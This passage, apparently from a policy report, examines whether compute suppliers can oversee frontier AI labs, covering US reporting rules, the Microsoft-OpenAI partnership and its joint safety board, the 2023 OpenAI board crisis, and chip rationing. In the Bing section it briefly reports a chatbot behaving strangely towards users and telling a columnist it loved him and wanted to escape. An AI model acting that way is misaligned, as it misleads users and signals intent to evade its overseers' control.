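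A training run is harder to split than a bank deposit, because the chips must exchange results quickly and developers prefer a single connected cluster. But distance has become less of an obstacle. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, although it controlled all of them and the links between them. Heim and Egan suggest that suppliers could compare lists of customers approaching the threshold, using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names on more than one list. The suppliers would need assurance that this did not violate antitrust law. Commerce could also collect figures every six months on how much compute customers in each region use, and look for unusual growth just below the threshold.

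Frontier labs complicate this further because they rent from several suppliers for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI has contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and AWS, among others. No single supplier could give a regulator a full account of what OpenAI was training, even if nobody was hiding anything.

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, and some specialised models that could help design biological or chemical weapons need relatively little. Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold regularly and using other safeguards for small specialised models.

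### What the government would have learned about OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commerce Department's draft rule exempted American customers, so the government would have learned nothing from it about either company. Extending the identity checks to American customers would have added very little, because the two companies' names, addresses and main investors were public and the press covered their cloud contracts in detail.

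While Biden's order was in force, the government also had better sources of information than cloud providers' records. The order required American developers of the largest models to report on their training, security and safety test results. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine major new models before release. Such tests can show what a model can do, which a cloud provider can't learn from its billing records.

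A supplier's report would have been most useful for checking what the labs said, the verifier's role that Heim and colleagues describe. If a lab had reported one cluster of 50,000 chips and its supplier's records showed a second running at a steady high load for a month, officials would have had a specific reason to ask about the second cluster. Labs rarely announce when they start a training run, so the government could also have learned the dates and sizes of runs from these reports. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic concealed a run from officials, so it is hard to say how often such a check would have found anything.

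The check would have mattered more after January 2025, when Trump revoked the order and ended its reporting duties. A supplier's report might then have been the only information about a lab's training that federal law required. But a government that wanted that information had at least as much power to restore the labs' own duty to report as to impose a new one on their suppliers.

A lab with its own data centre would have escaped these reports unless the rules also covered in-house compute. Egan and Heim thought the president would probably have to issue a new order for that. Biden's order had already done part of this by requiring any company that acquired or owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to tell the government its location and computing power, whether the company rented the cluster out or used it itself.

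## Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

Microsoft had more ways to influence a frontier lab than any other compute supplier, although no US rule required it to oversee OpenAI. From 2019 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and largest investor, and it held a licence to OpenAI's technology. If renting compute ever gave an outsider leverage over a lab's conduct, Microsoft should have had that leverage.

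Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that went to trial in spring 2026, in which Elon Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, alleges that it abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders and Microsoft, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra (2026). His lawyers chose many of the public exhibits to support that claim, so they had more reason to include messages in which Microsoft gave OpenAI orders than messages in which it urged caution.

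### OpenAI as an ordinary customer

OpenAI first rented computing from Amazon. According to a Microsoft presentation from August 2016, the deal gave OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, found the presentation when it read more than 200 of the court documents. Altman disliked Amazon's conditions, especially those on marketing, and persuaded Microsoft to donate $50 million of computing over three years. OpenAI then made Azure its main cloud.

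In 2017 OpenAI asked Microsoft for 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives refused because they would have lost too much money on the deal, and OpenAI ran the project on Google's servers instead.

The next winter Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable AI chips. OpenAI had the better fallback at that point, and Scott worried that without a new deal from Microsoft it would return to Amazon and criticise Azure in public.

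### What Microsoft bought from 2019

After early success at the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's founders decided they needed a far larger computer, and they struggled to agree on how to pay for it. In 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest another billion. In exchange, OpenAI gave it exclusive cloud rights and a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology. The licence did not cover anything OpenAI built after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most human work.

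Microsoft also gained the right to approve "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could block any of these decisions on its own. The examples in OpenAI's internal memo all concern the company's structure and finances, not how it trains or tests models.

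Microsoft invested up to $2 billion more in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Part of the money came as credit for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The press reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of the investment was computing credit released in stages. A supplier that invests this way can threaten to withhold both computing power and funding. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, had predicted in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure sales would earn far more than the investment itself.

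Fortune (2023) saw documents describing the terms of the $10 billion deal and concluded that OpenAI was in effect "lending the company to Microsoft" until it had repaid the investment with a profit. Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, so it could learn much more about this customer than it had about Unit 8200, whose files it would not open. But Microsoft got this access through its investment and licence, and a supplier that only rented out machines would not have had it.

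Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, so it diverted scarce chips from its own AI teams. According to GeekWire, he called the decision a "one-way door" and said Microsoft had taken on a "massive dependency." In a 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft would become like IBM, whose early personal computers had helped make Microsoft dominant.

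The exclusive supply contract weakened OpenAI's bargaining position because OpenAI could not simply rent a replacement cluster from Google. The licence strengthened Microsoft's position by letting it keep selling products based on existing models even if OpenAI failed. But Microsoft could not easily replace the people who would build the next model, which limited how hard it could push OpenAI.

### The joint safety board

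In 2021 the two companies set up a process for reviewing models before release, run by a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) described it in a submission for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to pass a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, sometimes with help from outside testers. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then separately reviewed its own products.

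This came closer to the checkpoint that Egan and Heim had in mind than anything Amazon did with Parler, because a supplier examined evidence about a lab's models and could object before the public used them. But Microsoft was preparing to sell those models, so it stood to gain from a quick approval. Microsoft's submission does not mention any model that the board delayed or rejected.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times that the company's safety processes, including the joint board, rarely slowed anything down. He said that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it used the then unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, he said,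 and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

Microsoft's spokesman first replied that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, but Microsoft reportedly withdrew that denial after the article appeared. The spokesman also said a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

Other evidence about the tests is consistent with Kokotajlo's account but does not prove it. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* cites a forum post of 23 November 2022 in which a user in India complained about a misbehaving chatbot called "Sidney". OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August, so the chatbot could have been using it. But Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", so the user may have been talking to one of those instead.

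Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial that the companies launched test versions in India without initial safety or board approval, according to Courthouse News. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, but Campbell's testimony and Microsoft's apparent retreat make it more likely than not that the approval was missing. If so, Microsoft bypassed a safety check that it helped to run.

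OpenAI also appears to have been more cautious than Microsoft about the public launch of Bing's chatbot. *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* (Warren) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to add GPT-4 to Bing slowly. Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. The chatbot soon told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft then limited the number of replies in each session (Roach, Digital Trends), which it could do quickly because Bing was its own product.

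The board also depended on OpenAI to submit its models. Piedmont Exedra reported that at the trial Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo represented OpenAI's opponent, and his claim is not established fact.

### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which controlled the company, dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, had written a report accusing Altman of lying repeatedly and creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely.

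Microsoft had no seat on the board. Mira Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Microsoft's approval rights evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive. By that night, Brockman, the head of research and several other researchers had resigned, and many more employees had told Altman and Brockman they would follow.

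On Saturday evening Nadella sent Altman a plan from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The plan would let Altman and his colleagues continue their work at a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. Microsoft had prepared the papers and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the shares they had not yet received would cost about $25 billion.

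The directors did not reinstate Altman that weekend. On Sunday they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his team. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) reports that 745 of the 770 employees eventually signed it.

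Altman spent Tuesday negotiating a new board and consulted Microsoft's executives by text message. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He later testified that he objected to their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. Smith thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too risky, but Summers joined anyway. Nadella said Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore him.

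That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board made up of the technology executive Bret Taylor, Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined later.

### Why the directors gave way

The staff revolt began before Microsoft offered anyone a job, so Microsoft did not start it. Sutskever testified that he changed his vote because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. If almost all the employees had left, the board would still have controlled the company and its computing contract, but OpenAI would have had hardly anyone to use the machines.

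Microsoft made the employees' threat easier to carry out. The employees had money at stake because Altman's dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft estimated that it would spend about $32 million on each of the 770 employees, nearly twice in total what it had invested in OpenAI. It already owned the data centres and held the licence, so its willingness to spend that much suggests that it valued the people highly. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for them to join a competitor. He also wanted to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News.

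Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology let it offer OpenAI's employees something other employers could not. Google or Amazon could also have supplied jobs, money and a large cluster, but neither had a licence to OpenAI's models, and employees who left could not have taken the code with them. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft had the people, computing, data and rights to continue if OpenAI disappeared.

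Compute made Microsoft's offer more credible, since the researchers could not continue their work without a very large cluster. Microsoft could have used its control of compute more directly by threatening to cut off OpenAI's service. Forbes reported that weekend that investors hoped to force the board to act through a staff revolt, a possible lawsuit and the withholding of Microsoft's cloud credits. None of the trial testimony or court documents described in the press shows Microsoft threatening to cut off service. Musk's lawyers would have wanted to show the jury such a threat, so its absence is some evidence that Microsoft made none, although a threat made by telephone might have left no record.

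A cutoff would also have harmed Microsoft. Its customers used OpenAI's models through Azure, and an outage would have given the employees another reason to leave for a rival. The directors might still have considered the possibility of one, especially since they could not easily switch suppliers.

The staff revolt was probably the main cause of the board's retreat. Microsoft's offer strengthened the revolt by giving employees somewhere to go together, with money, compute and rights to the technology. The public evidence does not show how much each of these factors mattered. Even if OpenAI had owned its data centres, Microsoft could have made much the same offer if it had spare chips and had kept its licence.

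The outcome weakened the directors who had tried to discipline OpenAI's management. They had dismissed Altman mainly over his honesty, but their defeat also mattered for safety. The nonprofit board had been the body best placed to stop OpenAI on safety grounds, and employees had shown they could overrule it with a large investor's help. When Musk's lawyer asked why Nadella had not suggested directors with a background in safety, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

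### The end of exclusive supply

OpenAI wanted capacity faster than Microsoft was prepared to build it. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre project with Oracle and the investor SoftBank, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new business before going to another supplier. In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure. Microsoft also said it had approved OpenAI's ability to build more capacity, primarily for research and training. Until then, Microsoft had a say in whether OpenAI could start providing its own compute.

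A right of first refusal gives a supplier almost no power to restrain a lab, because the lab can buy a cluster elsewhere if the supplier declines to provide one. A supplier with an exclusive contract can leave the lab without a cluster by refusing.

OpenAI still needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. A large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could have delayed the investment by withholding approval.

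The companies bargained over what Microsoft's earlier investment was worth. A lower valuation for OpenAI would have given Microsoft a larger share of the new company. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, and OpenAI's bankers valued it at $353 billion. They agreed on a 32.5 per cent stake for Microsoft, which fell to roughly 27 per cent after new investors joined. The smaller stake was worth about $135 billion, more than ten times what Microsoft had invested.

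Under terms published on 28 October (Microsoft, 2025), Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, which made OpenAI a very large part of Microsoft's backlog. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Under the earlier agreement, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to future technology by declaring that the company had reached AGI. The new terms require an independent panel to verify any such declaration.

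The October agreement said that OpenAI was "now able" to publish certain open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own machines, if they met agreed capability criteria. It also let OpenAI sell some products through other clouds. The earlier terms had therefore given Microsoft some leverage over OpenAI's releases, but Microsoft mainly used its rights to protect its own sales.

OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with AWS six days later. According to index.vn, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion to the AWS contract over eight years. That would bring the total to $138 billion, more than half the new Azure commitment. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers.

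The two companies amended their agreement again on 27 April. Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products would normally appear on Azure first, but OpenAI could sell all of them through any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, regardless of its progress towards AGI, but the total was capped. The news site The Information reported that the cap was $38 billion.

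| Agreement | What Microsoft gave up | What OpenAI gave up |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Exclusive supply of new capacity | Money committed to more Azure services |
| October 2025 | Right of first refusal and exclusive sale of some products | $250 billion for Azure, the cap on Microsoft's returns, and its board's power to end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI |
| April 2026 | Exclusive licence, remaining exclusive sales rights, and unlimited revenue-share payments | Its share of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI products, and the chance to end its own payments by reaching AGI |

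OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had already written in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single compute provider three years earlier and now used several. Mondaq's *What the OpenAI/Microsoft and Anthropic/Amazon Deals Reveal about Power, Optionality and Value* cautions that leaving a supplier is not easy even for a customer that is free to do so, because engineers tune models and software to particular hardware. In 2026 Microsoft could still disrupt OpenAI's work by withdrawing service, but it could no longer keep OpenAI from taking its next project to another supplier.

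### Did Microsoft make OpenAI safer?

Microsoft's clearest influence on OpenAI's conduct was to make it more commercial. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the most-cited goal inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with large companies. Microsoft applied this pressure through its investment decisions and, as far as the documents show, did not threaten to withhold compute. But OpenAI needed the investment largely to pay for compute, so Microsoft's power as an investor is hard to separate completely from its power as a compute supplier.

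In January 2023 Nadella also asked Altman when the paid version of ChatGPT would be ready and said that sooner was best. OpenAI introduced it on 1 February. Altman already wanted to move fast because the service had run out of capacity and turned away 50 million people, so Nadella may have made little difference to the date.

The best evidence for an effect in the other direction is the joint safety board's review of GPT-4. OpenAI said it spent six months making the model safer before releasing it, and the review may have improved that work. But OpenAI had its own reasons to test GPT-4, and neither company has publicly identified a change that Microsoft required.

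Microsoft had another opportunity in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI and the company disbanded the team they had led, which worked on how to control very powerful AI. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". By then Microsoft had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat that July and said it was confident in OpenAI's direction, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Competition regulators were examining the partnership at the time, so Microsoft may have had legal reasons to leave. Microsoft is not publicly known to have asked OpenAI to change its safety work.

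On the available evidence, Microsoft's power over OpenAI mostly favoured faster commercial growth. No public evidence shows that Microsoft used its control of compute to make OpenAI delay a model, test it more thoroughly or train it differently. Microsoft may have made private requests that went unrecorded, and these are harder to rule out because the documents in Musk's lawsuit are only a selection.

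Microsoft and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, could each have blocked OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Microsoft negotiated over its stake, its licence and OpenAI's spending on Azure. The attorneys general, unlike Microsoft, asked for safety commitments. Before letting the restructuring proceed, they obtained a commitment that the new company's directors would put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when deciding safety and security questions. They also secured a role for the nonprofit's safety committee, which could halt a model's release. Their power came from OpenAI's legal status as a charity, and they would have had it even if OpenAI had owned every chip it used.

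## Who gets chips in a shortage

People at OpenAI complained that Microsoft delivered too little compute, too slowly, but Microsoft is not known to have threatened to cut OpenAI off. When demand exceeds supply, a supplier can hurt a customer while still serving it, by filling another buyer's order first, shipping only part of an order, or charging more for extra capacity. The supplier doesn't need to prove that the customer broke any rules, and the customer may never learn why its machines came late. This would have been the easiest way for a supplier to slow a lab down over safety.

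A late chip delivery can delay a lab's work by less time than the chips were delayed. Suppose a lab orders 100,000 chips for a 29-day training run, and the supplier delivers half on time and half three months late. If the lab starts with 50,000 chips and each works as efficiently as it would in the full set, the run takes 58 days and finishes 29 days late. If no chips arrive for three months, the run is delayed by the full 90 days unless the lab takes machines away from other work.

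In a shortage, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, decides which cloud companies and labs to supply first. Each cloud company then divides its chips between its own products and the customers who rent from it. A lab that rents depends on both decisions, and would still depend on Nvidia's if it bought its own chips.

### Nvidia's choice of buyers

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Nvidia received orders for far more H100 chips than it could get made. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that buyers waited eight to eleven months for delivery before the delay shortened in early 2024. Being rich did not get a buyer chips sooner. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, told financial analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to dinner and begged him for chips.

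CoreWeave, a small cloud company that began by mining cryptocurrency, did unusually well. It was among the first to offer the H100, and Nvidia invested a reported $100 million in it in April 2023. Microsoft then rented chips from CoreWeave, and CNBC reported that it did so to make sure OpenAI had enough computing power.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to favour CoreWeave, which, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft, was not designing its own AI chips. Brian Venturo, a co-founder of CoreWeave, told the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics that this probably helped his company get chips at its peers' expense. But Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia allocated its chips fairly and tried not to send them to customers whose data centres weren't ready. CoreWeave built quickly, so it would have done well under that policy too.

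The Information reported in 2023 that Nvidia had started asking cloud companies who their customers were. Nvidia apparently wanted to know where its scarce chips would end up. The following year, the US government proposed asking a similar question about foreign customers, for security reasons.

Rivals accused Nvidia of delaying orders to punish disloyal customers. Jonathan Ross, who founded the competing chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that buyers kept their meetings with him secret because they feared Nvidia would deliver their orders late. Ross was trying to sell chips to the same buyers, and he did not name any of them.

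That September, Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to customers who used only its technology or bought its complete systems. Nvidia replied that it won business on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them. A few months earlier, France's competition authority had raised concerns about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The Justice Department does not appear to have brought a case by October 2026, so the accusation remains unproven.

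A lab with enough buying power can restrict supply to its rivals. The chip maker Cerebras disclosed in the *Risk Factors* section of its 2026 share prospectus that its contract with OpenAI stops it from selling certain products and services to certain named competitors.

### How Microsoft divides its capacity

Microsoft's executives have described how they ration chips more openly than most suppliers have. In the early years they favoured OpenAI over Microsoft's own AI teams. In October 2024 Nadella told investors that Microsoft was turning away customers who wanted to rent raw chips for training, because it had so much demand from customers running finished models.

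A year later Microsoft was short of capacity for those customers too. Hood, its finance chief, said in October 2025 that Azure bore most of the shortfall, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the call. Microsoft gave priority to its own products, including its office assistant M365 Copilot, its security software and the programming site GitHub. Nadella added that the company had to pay for its own research and models, as CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported. He also said that whenever Microsoft turned down business, he felt better the next day.

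In January 2026 Hood said Azure's growth would have been "over 40" per cent if Microsoft had given it all the AI chips that arrived in the previous two quarters, according to Converge Digest. Microsoft had reported 39 per cent. Hood gave no upper limit, so the growth Microsoft gave up may have been small or large. According to CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings*, she told analysts to read Microsoft's forecasts for Azure as a guide to how much capacity it had allocated, not as a direct result of its spending on data centres.

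These statements are good evidence because investors wanted faster Azure growth and Hood was admitting that Microsoft had chosen to forgo some of it. Microsoft did so because it favoured its own products and research, and Nadella said it was also selective about deals that were too concentrated, earned too little or did not fit its long-term strategy. He did not mention how customers tested their models.

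Azure kept growing during the shortage. Martin (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that Azure's sales rose 48 per cent in the quarter to September 2026, when Microsoft added 24 data centres.

### OpenAI's complaints and Stargate

OpenAI's complaints about Microsoft became public mostly through unnamed people. In October 2024, the New York Times reported that some OpenAI employees thought Microsoft would be to blame if another company reached human-level AI first. That same month, The Information reported that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told shareholders that Microsoft was not moving fast enough.

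Altman publicly discussed the shortage without blaming Microsoft. When OpenAI released its GPT-4.5 model in February 2025, he said the company was "out of GPUs". At first, only subscribers paying $200 a month got the model, and those on the $20 plan waited about a week. That spring, a new image generator attracted so many users that Altman warned of delays to future releases. His statements show that OpenAI ran short of chips, but not whether Microsoft was slow to supply them. OpenAI's demand may have grown faster than anyone had planned for.

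OpenAI responded by finding more suppliers. Microsoft allowed it to use Oracle's servers from June 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

Stargate gave OpenAI more say over where and when its data centres were built, but OpenAI still rented much of the capacity. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe put up the buildings, and Oracle installed the chips and rented them to OpenAI. Oracle could still withhold capacity there, but OpenAI had some protection because it no longer needed Microsoft and Oracle to deliver everything on time.

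### xAI and Oracle

xAI went further. It trained its Grok 2 model on about 24,000 H100 chips rented from Oracle, according to Musk, and the two companies then discussed a much larger deal, reportedly worth $10 billion. In July 2024 The Information reported that the talks had ended. Its sources said that Musk wanted the new cluster sooner than Oracle thought possible, and that Oracle worried about the power supply at the site he preferred.

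Musk publicly confirmed that xAI would build its own cluster of 100,000 chips. He wrote that the company could catch up only by being faster than every other AI company, and that it needed its "own hands on the steering wheel". By his account, xAI had the cluster, called Colossus, running in a former appliance factory in Memphis after 122 days.

Oracle's schedule was too slow for Musk, but Oracle did not refuse xAI, and neither side has suggested that they disagreed about safety. Musk had a fallback because Nvidia would sell him chips directly. He had also moved xAI ahead of Tesla, his car company, in the queue for chips. Nvidia emails obtained by CNBC show that in December 2023 he redirected 12,000 H100s from Tesla to his social network X, which worked closely with xAI. Musk said Tesla had nowhere to install them at the time.

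### Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 when the company applied to sell shares to the public, gives the most detailed account of a lab's position. American companies must tell investors about serious risks in such a filing, so their lawyers list things that might happen as well as things that have.

Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which need compute for their own AI products, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its compute orders might also reveal enough about its operations to help these companies compete with it. The same companies sell Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers, and those sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in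 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A cloud company that wanted to hold Anthropic back could therefore give it fewer chips, promote a rival model to its customers, or do both. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists pricing, placement and access to capacity among the ways Anthropic said cloud companies could disadvantage it.

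Before the filing was made public, RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relayed reports that a leaked draft described Anthropic as already struggling to get enough capacity because the big clouds increasingly saw it as a competitor. The warnings quoted from the public filing concern only what the clouds could do. By then, Amazon and Google had together contracted to supply Anthropic with more than $220 billion of computing, so even if they were reluctant, they were far from refusing.

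Anthropic was short of compute. It said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and that compute bought at short notice usually cost more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It had plenty of money, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Anthropic had to order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its supply in 2026 depended largely on how much it had been willing to order in 2025.

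Anthropic has responded by buying from almost every supplier. It spent years developing software that assigns work to different kinds of chip across those suppliers. Tom's Hardware compiled the main deals from the filing. Some of the amounts are minimum payments and others are upper limits or estimates, so they are not strictly comparable.

| Supplier | Main chips | Amount ($ billion) | Period |
|---|---|---:|---|
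| Broadcom | Google's TPUs | About 161.2 | Five-year leases |
| Google and other TPU providers | Google's TPUs | 125–150 | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 |
| Google | Google's TPUs | At least 114.5 | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least 110 | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least 44.9 | To May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to 44.6 | Into 2033 |
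| Lambda | Nvidia | About 41.3 | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD | Over 20 | From 2027 |

No single company in the table could shut Anthropic down by withdrawing. But the deals are much more concentrated by chip than by company. TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom, account for just over half of the total. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates that Broadcom chips will make up more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade.

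Large advance orders also leave fewer chips for everyone else, including start-ups that cannot sign ten-year contracts. Kailash Nadh, chief technology officer of the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, told Financial Express that alliances between labs and cloud companies let them capture even more of the scarce hardware.

### Chip makers, landlords, power and lenders

Anthropic is also reducing its dependence on cloud providers through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found one of the leases in another company's filings. TeraWulf, a data-centre owner, is leasing about 401 megawatts of capacity in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for 20 years, with delivery in late 2027 and early 2028.

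Anthropic has more direct control over these sites than over a cloud account, but it owns very little of them. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. By self-provisioning, Anthropic has replaced a few cloud companies with a longer list of chip makers, landlords, power companies and lenders.

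The chip makers have the strongest position. A lab that owns its chips can keep using them without the manufacturer's approval, but it will want the next generation within a year or two. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, for their most advanced chips. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that Anthropic told investors that efforts to build enough factories elsewhere were at an early stage and might not reduce this risk much in the foreseeable future. TSMC could in principle slow every leading lab at once, but it mostly sells to chip designers and knows even less than a cloud company about what a lab is training.

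A lack of electricity can delay a lab that already has chips. Nadella said on a podcast in late 2025 that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with electricity. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that Anthropic has contracted from capacity that has power and permits. In Memphis, the local grid could not supply enough electricity for Colossus at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Residents and environmental groups opposed the turbines because of air pollution, and xAI had to seek permits from the county health department. Outsiders therefore gained some influence over xAI when it built its own data center, though the health department's authority covers the turbines' exhaust and not the model.

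Lenders have put conditions on Anthropic's conduct, but these conditions don't encourage caution. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for leased chips. The loans are notes that can convert into shares, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest accumulates instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises from 9 to 13 per cent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, that increase would add about $1.7 billion in interest in the first year. Rijo reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

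Suppose Anthropic finished a model and wanted to hold it back for six months of further tests. If the delay pushed its revenue below the agreed level, it would pay more to borrow and might lose some of Google's money. These terms give Anthropic a financial reason to release sooner that an ordinary rental contract would not, though a short delay might not matter, since it has other products to sell. Anthropic has told investors that selling shares could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

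### Safety and the effect of delay

No compute supplier is publicly known to have made a lab's chips depend on safety, except SpaceX, which has said it wants to be able to take capacity back from Anthropic. Nvidia said it allocated chips based on fairness and readiness, while its critics alleged that it rewarded loyalty. Microsoft cited its own products, profit and strategy. A supplier could have secretly delayed a careless lab's chips, but it would have gained little, because a lab that does not know why its chips are late has no reason to change its behaviour.

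The clearest link between chip allocation and safety was inside OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to the safety team led by Sutskever and Leike. Fortune reported the following May, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received that much and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. When Leike resigned, he said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI decided how to divide the compute it had, and because of the shortage, safety research competed with products for the same chips.

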